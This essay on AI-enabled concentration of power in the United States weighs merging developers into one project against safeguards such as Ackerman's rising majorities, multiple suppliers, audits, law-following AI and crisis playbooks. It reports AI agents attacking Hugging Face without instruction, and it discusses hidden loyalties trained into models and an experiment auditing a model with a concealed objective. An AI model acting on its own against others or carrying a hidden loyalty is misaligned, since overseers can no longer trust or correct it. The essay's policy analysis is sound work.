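Whoever controlled the best AI would at first have only a head start over foreign governments and other companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that the leader could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme scenario, in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the whole world. The essay calls this scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast, large and concentrated the growth in AI turns out to be.

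In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how a small lead could turn into a large difference in power. AI systems would run factories that make robots, and the robots would build more factories. In a toy example, the stock of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years at first, but they think it might eventually double in months or even faster. If one country waived its planning rules and the rest did not, it could soon have most of the world's industry. They worry that authoritarian governments would find it easier to waive these rules.

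The advantage from a head start depends on how quickly output doubles. Suppose two countries grow at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If output doubles every two and a half years, the leader's economy is about 15 per cent larger than the other's. If it doubles every six months, the leader's is twice as large, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as large. Research could work similarly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms at one point improve 50 times faster than they would with human researchers alone, so a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary progress.

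Yet none of this makes the lead permanent. As long as both countries grow at the same rate, the second stays six months behind. If both reach the same physical limits, the second catches up six months after the leader stops growing. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use it to stop the other country, by force, sabotage or a treaty on its own terms. A group that wanted power only over its own country would face a much easier task, because it would need to stay ahead of its domestic opponents only long enough to replace the people who could remove it.

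### How concentrated AI development is

Merging three leading companies would be much easier than merging thirty. The four figures in these works measure different things, and two of them are assumptions in a story.

| Subject | Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the GPQA Diamond rankings | First place on one test of difficult science questions | Record to April 2025 |
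| Cost of entry | More than $1 billion for the largest training run by early 2027 | The cost of training a single model | Estimate from 2024 |
| Chip supply | TSMC of Taiwan makes over 80% of American AI chips | Manufacturing, which is separate from design and sales | Assumption for August 2027 |
| Computing capacity | 20% for the leading company, 70% for all American companies, 10% for China | Share of the world's AI computing that each can use, including any it rents | Assumption for August 2027 |

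The first two figures come from *AI-Enabled Coups* and the other two from *AI 2027*. A ranking doesn't show how close the competitors are. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months. AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, released a new scenario in early 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, because several companies now seemed to be competing for the lead. In that scenario, the leader's two main challengers are only a month behind. The Chinese model that matched Fable's exploit code is further evidence, though only on one narrow task, that the few leading developers are fairly close together. A merger is practical because there are so few of them, but each also has some ability to check the others because none is far ahead.

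Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the number of leading AI developers to shrink. Training costs are rising quickly, and a company that has paid for a model can serve extra customers cheaply, which favours the largest firms. A government merger would concentrate the industry faster. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies together have two and a half times as much computing capacity as OpenBrain before the merger, and less than half as much afterwards.

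A president who merged the American AI developers into one project would still not control everything it needs. The project would rely on chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* consider blockading or invading.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single project usually begin with security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. If so, a lead in research may be worth little, because spies can copy a model once a company has developed it. A government could guard one site more easily than five. But a single site also puts everything worth stealing in one place, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. The government could also help several companies protect themselves, so the security argument supports state protection more than it supports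 a merger.

Merging would also stop American companies from racing one another. Aschenbrenner hopes a project with a clear lead could delay a training run for a few months while researchers checked that the last model was safe. This would help, but it would not end the race with China and might make it worse. The commission explicitly intended its proposed programme for racing. In *AI 2027*, the president merges the American projects and later chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from July for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, in which multiple companies in multiple countries would keep working. Slowing down therefore does not require a single project, although it would require a treaty that neither government seems close to signing.

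Aschenbrenner's best argument is that the government should command superintelligence, as it does nuclear weapons. He relies on elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders to keep the government in check, and notes that nobody gives private companies nuclear arsenals for that purpose. This is a strong objection to leaving superintelligence with a chief executive. But AI could remove the check that generals provide, and the nuclear chain of command is a poor model because the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

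Opponents of a single project mostly worry that it would have no rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power. *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately argues only one side, against a single project, but it accepts that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Rivals with equally good AI could examine each other's models for hidden loyalties. If one project were far ahead, outsiders might have no AI capable of checking its models.

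Competition protects the public better against an ambitious chief executive than against a president. If one company tried to seize power, its competitors would have the means and a reason to resist. But companies that all want the government's business may restrain it very little. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI took its place within hours. Competition would restrain a president more if Congress, the courts, the opposition and the public could use AI as good as the president's.

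Between these extremes, a single closely supervised project could do the most expensive part of the training, then license the result to competing companies to build products from. Nobody could then charge monopoly prices for the products, but whoever ran the project could still hide a loyalty in the model or cut off a company they disliked. Countries could also share control of a project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* calls this the most desirable of the feasible options, but gives bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power as reasons for doubt.

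A government can merge companies later, but it may not be able to separate them again. Separating RCA from its parent companies took thirteen years, and RCA had nothing like superintelligence to help it resist. This is a good reason to keep several projects for as long as possible. Aschenbrenner would answer that a merger in the middle of a crisis would be chaotic, and that the government needs a couple of years to prepare. But the government could use those years to improve security and train officials without merging any companies.

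### How well the assumptions hold up

These forecasts are less independent than they look. Finnveden helped to write both *AI-Enabled Coups* and *AGI and Lock-in*, and *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's work on power grabs and industrial growth. *AI 2027* was, however, tested in about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people. It also warns that its uncertainty increases greatly after 2026, when almost all the scenario's events involving government control take place.

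Timing is the easiest assumption to check. Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but its median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025, its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was moved a year and a half later. A delay of a few years would not refute the argument, and it would give governments longer to prepare. The idea that a shock would lead to a merger has had one mild test, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The government responded with a voluntary accord two months later. Nobody died in that attack, and a deadly one could have a very different effect.

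The scenarios also disagree about whether the AI would obey. For humans to seize power and keep it, the AI must follow its leaders even when they break the law, and must have no conflicting aims of its own. The Hugging Face agents were not that reliable, since they attacked another company without being told to. *AI 2027* points out that if developers do learn to make AI obey one person, they could very likely make it obey the law as well. The outcome would then depend largely on who writes the rules and who can inspect them. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would still let a model refuse illegal orders, at least on paper. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic gives officials a way to punish refusals they dislike.

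Speed matters because courts and elections take time. In *AI 2027*, only six months pass between the creation of the committee and superintelligence. Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after suing, so a court can act within six months if someone knows enough to bring a case, but an election usually comes too late. Robots would probably arrive more slowly than software. In the scenario, converted factories produce a million robots, vehicles and other machines a month by mid-2028, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that new high-tech factories now take one to three years to build. Rozenshtein's system for controlling officials needs no robots. Civil servants may therefore lose their ability to resist some years before soldiers do, and with much less public alarm.

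Foreign governments could prevent an American group from dominating the world, but they would have little reason to defend American elections. Their AI programmes would also be the usual excuse for keeping the project secret and united. The group could therefore lock in its power inside the United States even if China were strong, and China's strength could even help it keep that power.

The domestic opposition in *AI 2027* seems too weak. Congress issues subpoenas and approves some payments to displaced workers, and the courts hardly appear. In 2026, by contrast, courts ruled against the president over tariffs and Anthropic, and voters took Congress away from his party. Neither faced an opponent with superintelligent advice, but both would have years to act before anyone had it. The main protection in the scenario is disagreement among the committee's ten to twenty members, who can watch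 one another but could also settle their differences in private and agree to keep everyone else out.

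## Safeguards proposed for an AI emergency

Most safeguards that researchers propose would either end an emergency power unless many people agree to keep it, or stop any single group from controlling the most capable AI. Few would stop a government that had a large, loyal majority and was willing to change the law. Some would also slow the response to a real danger, and a government that acts too late can lose control of AI.

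### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ordinary sunset clauses require the same majority at every renewal. In Israel, for example, a state of emergency can last at most a year, but the Knesset can renew it by simple majority any number of times.

Bruce Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution*. The president could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then approve the emergency for about two months by a simple majority. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. The table applies these thresholds to a chamber of 100 members who all vote.

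| Vote | Needed to continue under Ackerman's rule | Enough to end it under Ackerman's rule | Enough to end it under an ordinary sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 60 | 41 | 50 |
| Third | 70 | 31 | 50 |
| Fourth and later | 80 | 21 | 50 |

Suppose the governing party has 55 of 100 seats and always votes to renew. An ordinary sunset clause would never end the emergency while the party kept its majority. Under Ackerman's rule, the party would need 5 votes from its opponents at the second vote, 15 at the third and 25 at the fourth. Viktor Orbán's two-thirds majority in Hungary could have won the second vote alone but not the third, which would come four months after the first. It could also have amended the constitution to remove the rule. The rule makes each renewal harder than the last, whereas in the toy model of lock-in each renewal made the next one safer.

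Ackerman argues that terrorism does not threaten the survival of an established democracy. He thinks emergency powers exist to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack, and that the main danger is a government that stays too strong afterwards. He doubts that courts alone can contain this danger. The Supreme Court upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans in 1944, and Congress waited until 1988 to compensate the people who had been detained.

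The Roman Republic, which inspired Ackerman, was even stricter. A dictator served for at most six months, could not be renewed, and depended on the Senate for money. The consul who appointed him could not appoint himself. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none broke the time limit. Sulla and Caesar later revived the office and ignored the limit.

The easiest way round Ackerman's rule is to pass emergency powers as ordinary law. *Permanent Emergency*, an article on how emergency constitutions fail, argues that France's emergency ended only formally, because parliament kept several of the powers this way. Ackerman's rising thresholds would make this more tempting. In a legislature of 100, a government with 60 supporters could not renew the emergency at the third vote, but it would need only 51 to pass the same powers as an ordinary statute. A legislature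 could require any such statute to have its own expiry date and a separate vote. In the United States, though, a later Congress could repeal that requirement, so only a constitutional amendment would make it secure.

The rule also lets 21 members end an emergency that the other 79 want to keep. Ackerman is writing about occasional attacks, and he says no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. Some AI dangers would last, such as a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. Controlling such a model would require ordinary legislation, and the rule would at least make the government start debating it within months.

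Ackerman also considers the objection that a new emergency procedure would tempt officials to use it in moderate crises. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, a reply to his article by Tribe and Gudridge (2004), criticises the whole idea of saving the Constitution by setting it aside in times of danger. Events in the United States in 2026 suggest a different problem. Officials took Anthropic's models off the market and delayed OpenAI's without declaring an emergency, so the rule would have applied to neither measure. To cover AI, the law would have to start the time limit when an agency uses a listed power, such as withdrawing a model from sale, whether or not the president has declared an emergency.

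### Dividing control of the models

Leicht wants civilian agencies to work alongside the intelligence agencies, because Congress can still see and correct what civilian agencies do. But they also need enough expertise to be worth consulting. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with 100 staff and $59.2 million a year. Congress had provided up to $10 million for each of 2024 and 2025. The best-paid AI evaluation job at CAISI's parent agency paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work. If CAISI cannot hire experts, it will have to rely on the judgement of the NSA or the companies, whatever its legal role.

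Legislators and judges could also have advanced AI. Forethought proposes that access to a system depend on what it can do. Few people would have military AI, and several government bodies would oversee it. Cyber tools would go first to those who protect critical systems. Systems that give strategic advice would be available widely, or at least to auditors and representatives of every political party. Otherwise a president might plan a confrontation with Congress using far better advice than its members had.

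This access would be of little use if the president or the supplier could withdraw it during a dispute or read what the opposition had asked. Congress would probably need its own contract and technical staff.

Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, in case one of them has built a hidden loyalty into its models. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of supplying a compromised model. A military that relies on one developer then has a 5 per cent chance that all its systems are compromised. With three developers, the chance that at least one model is compromised rises to 14 per cent, but the chance that all three are falls to 1 in 8,000.

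That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the loyal systems can stop the others. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough to carry out past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. The risks would also no longer be independent if one president could pressure all three developers.

Auditors would look for hidden loyalties before a model went into use. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a record of every change. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues shows why this access matters. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. The three successes are encouraging, although a chief executive trying to conceal a loyalty would presumably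 hide it better than researchers running a fair test.

Developers can also record a fingerprint of a finished model, a short string computed from its weights, and store it in several places. Any later change to the weights would produce a different string. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone trained into the model earlier, so Forethought proposes that separate teams control different stages of training and that several people review the code. These rules have to apply to senior executives too, because they are best placed to demand an exception.

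Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but hopes they would stop the larger number of people who would seize power only if it were easy. It also trusts contracts somewhat, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. That protection proved fairly weak in 2026, when the Pentagon could not make Anthropic change its terms but could buy from OpenAI instead.

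### Evaluators, investigators and whistleblowers

Leicht hopes that independent evaluators will become better at testing models than the NSA. The intelligence agencies could then no longer claim to be the only ones outside the companies who understand the danger. This hope has some basis, since two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

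The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican), provides for such evaluators under the name "independent verification organisations". Several state bills do the same. Leicht considers it the best idea before the current Congress, and in early August he was still urging members to pass something like it soon. Any bill that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

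Developers who choose and pay their own evaluators may prefer lenient ones, and an evaluator with only three or four possible customers has a strong financial reason not to fail any of them. The government could choose the evaluators instead, but a president might then favour friendly ones. Choosing them at random from an approved list would avoid much of this bias, though whoever approves the list could still introduce some.

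Leicht also likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but cannot regulate airlines. Such an agency would have little reason to exaggerate a danger, because its findings would not expand its own powers. It would also give the government an account of an incident that did not come from the intelligence agencies.

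Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to subpoena companies. They want it to improve on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. After investigating a Chinese breach of Microsoft's cloud service, that board called the company's security culture inadequate and blamed a series of avoidable errors. But its members worked part-time, it could not compel companies to cooperate, and it completed only three major investigations. Companies grew reluctant to share information during a fourth investigation, of Chinese intrusions into telephone networks, and the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025.

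Subpoena power would not have prevented those dismissals. Trump also removed members of the privacy board that had reviewed Section 702, and the courts are still deciding whether he had the authority to do so. A new investigative body would need members whom the president cannot easily remove, but Congress may not be able to guarantee them that protection.

Employees may notice a danger before any investigator. Existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a developer can often take serious risks without breaking the law. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements required staff to tell OpenAI about any contact with regulators. OpenAI released former employees from these agreements after public criticism.

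Senator Chuck Grassley and Obernolte introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Egan and colleagues found that Congress had taken no further action on it by 1 November 2025. The bill has the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

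This kind of law works best against a company. If the danger came from a classified government project, an employee would also need a lawful way to show the evidence to members of Congress from both parties. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would matter more as AI replaced the employees who might have spoken up. But false alarms could be a serious problem, and someone would have to decide who received the alerts.

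### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its user loyally within the law but refuse orders to break it. The paper also argues that programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier writers imagined, because current models can read and reason about laws as written. It proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies.

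AI systems trained to put the law above the head of state could replace some of the protection South Korea had in 2024, when soldiers were slow to enforce martial law. The developer would have to settle that priority in advance, because a system trained to follow both might carry out illegal orders.

Someone still has to decide what the law requires. An AI system that deferred to government lawyers and judges would have taken part in Stellar Wind and the bulk collection of telephone records. A system that relied on its own reading of the law might have refused, but it might also refuse a lawful order in a war.

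As a compromise, the system could refuse clearly illegal orders, such as to arrest legislators for voting, and carry out disputed ones while sending a record to a judge. This would help against a self-coup, in which an elected leader illegally seizes further power, but would do little to stop a leader from gaining power lawfully. Once a parliament has let a prime minister rule by decree, as Hungary's did, a system that follows the law will carry out the decrees. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup may not be illegal, such as training a hidden loyalty into a model, so developers would have to prohibit them separately.

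The power to decide could also pass to the developer, whose staff choose the rules and examples from which a model learns what is illegal. If the model acted on the company's own reading of the law, the company could have a wider and less visible veto over military operations than the one Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. The law is still a better standard than a company's values, because legislators write it and courts interpret it. Publishing the rules for disputed cases and having outsiders test the model would show how it applied them.

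Developers also need to know that the government will not punish them for this kind of training. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic may allow such punishment. Congress could specify that a refusal to break the law is never a reason to exclude a supplier.

An official who can retrain the model can remove its refusals. Technical staff often retrain models for ordinary research, so a complete ban on retraining would be impractical. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use any version that lacks safeguards, or not creating such versions at all.

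### Planning before the crisis

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top of the list. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how this failed in Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020 but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The paper proposes that governments instead work out what they must be able to do across many different crises, without predicting which one will occur.

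One scenario-planning method covers four kinds of AI crisis, including power concentration. Each kind has three yes-or-no questions, and the aim is to find a scenario for every combination of answers, which gives up to eight scenarios per kind. For power concentration, the questions are whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the people involved have authority to use the AI in that way, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If a president sent military robots to arrest legislators, the outcome would be intended and the use of AI unauthorised. The gradual drift that Leicht describes would be unintended, mostly lawful and under human control at every step.

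They then rate possible government responses, such as shutting down a model or bringing agencies together, against each scenario. The ratings cover whether the response is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and how much good and harm it would do. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 57 per cent for power concentration, 62 per cent for loss of control over AI, and 36 per cent for cyberattacks.

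These figures are only illustrative, since the pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities and the team did the rating itself. A more serious limitation is that the ratings assume a government acting in good faith. In some power-concentration scenarios the government is the danger, and its ability to cut off other people's computing would increase that danger. In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the rated capabilities was essential. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list may have a gap, or that the problem may not need an emergency response at all. The second seems more likely, because a group could win such a race without any sudden crisis.

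The most practical proposal is to decide now which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis. Otherwise, the agency with the most staff and the best access to secrets will probably take over, and it may be hard to move the job elsewhere afterwards.

Egan and colleagues want officials to write policy playbooks listing the legal powers available against each AI risk and who would have to be told. A group of agencies would report to Congress, quarterly at first, with unclassified versions for the public. Preparing these playbooks in advance should be safer than drafting rules in a panic. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act as a hasty law that gave the executive too much power.

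A list of powers would also help an official who wanted to abuse them, but keeping it secret would offer little protection. Leicht thinks anyone with a decent language model and copies of the export rules and the Defense Production Act could work out in an afternoon how a president might take over an AI company. The playbooks would be a better safeguard if they set an end date for every power, named someone outside the executive who must be told when it is used, and explained how an agency would return what it had taken, including copies of models.

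### The danger of acting too late

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes the best argument against worrying only about excessive power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies catastrophic risks from AI. He thinks governments might be unable to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided they had to, and that some of the lost control would be almost impossible to recover.

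A government that wants to contain a catastrophically dangerous model would do best to act before anyone trains it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

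Better algorithms make this harder every year. Estimates suggest that they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. At the highest, it would take about 30 in two years.

Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He thinks the spread of chips and society's growing dependence on AI would be difficult to undo. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, which people who fear lock-in would dispute. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he recommends acting early. Under his plan, governments would track existing chips, put location devices in new ones, require companies to report what their models can do, and keep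 chip production in a few places. They would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large cloud companies instead.

Barnett supports whistleblower protection and suggests outside audits, so his proposals partly overlap with the others. He also values concentrating AI in a few large, monitored data centres because this leaves fewer places to inspect. But that concentration would also make it much easier for a president who wanted to control AI to merge the developers, favour one or cut off another.

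The conflict is smaller if limits on AI development apply to everyone. A ceiling on training that also bound the security agencies would stop them from building a better model than anyone else's, while one that exempted a government project would help create the monopoly that Forethought fears. Barnett's plan relies on rival countries inspecting each other. This could help, because Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to look for a secret American project. The most important places to inspect would be military data centres, which would also be the hardest to inspect.

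Barnett does not estimate how likely governments are to act too late or to take too much power. His point about irreversibility is still hard to rebut, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas Congress can repeal a reporting rule. This is a reason to adopt controls early if a legislature could easily withdraw them, such as a register of chips, and to wait longer before adopting those that would be hard to undo, such as a merger of developers.

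### Which safeguards slow a response

| Safeguard | Effect in the first days of a crisis | Effect at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's rule | None, because the president can act alone | The legislature must vote about every two months |
| Playbooks and a named lead agency | Faster response | Officials must keep the plans up to date |
| Several AI suppliers | None if contracts are already in place | Slower and costlier purchasing |
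| Audits and outside evaluation | Delay only if the government needs a new model | Later releases |
| Law-following AI | Delay over disputed orders | More testing before use |
| Approval by several officials or a judge | Delay for every order it covers | The same |
| Investigators and whistleblower protection | Almost none | Companies and agencies must answer questions |

The CARES Act, the main American relief law of the Covid-19 pandemic, went from first negotiations to the president's signature in slightly over a week, according to Egan and colleagues. Congress can therefore act within Ackerman's first week or two if most members agree that the danger is real.

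Requiring audits would be harder to defend in a crisis, because the government might need a new, unaudited model to stop an attack. Officials could let such a model look for software flaws, with people checking its work, but still bar it from controlling weapons.

Joint approval is the most difficult safeguard to apply in an emergency. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should pass through several officers or need the consent of several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. But waiting even an hour for approval could be too long when software can spread in minutes. The same officials could approve a few narrow responses in advance, such as disconnecting an infected data centre, and still require joint approval for any order to use force inside the country.
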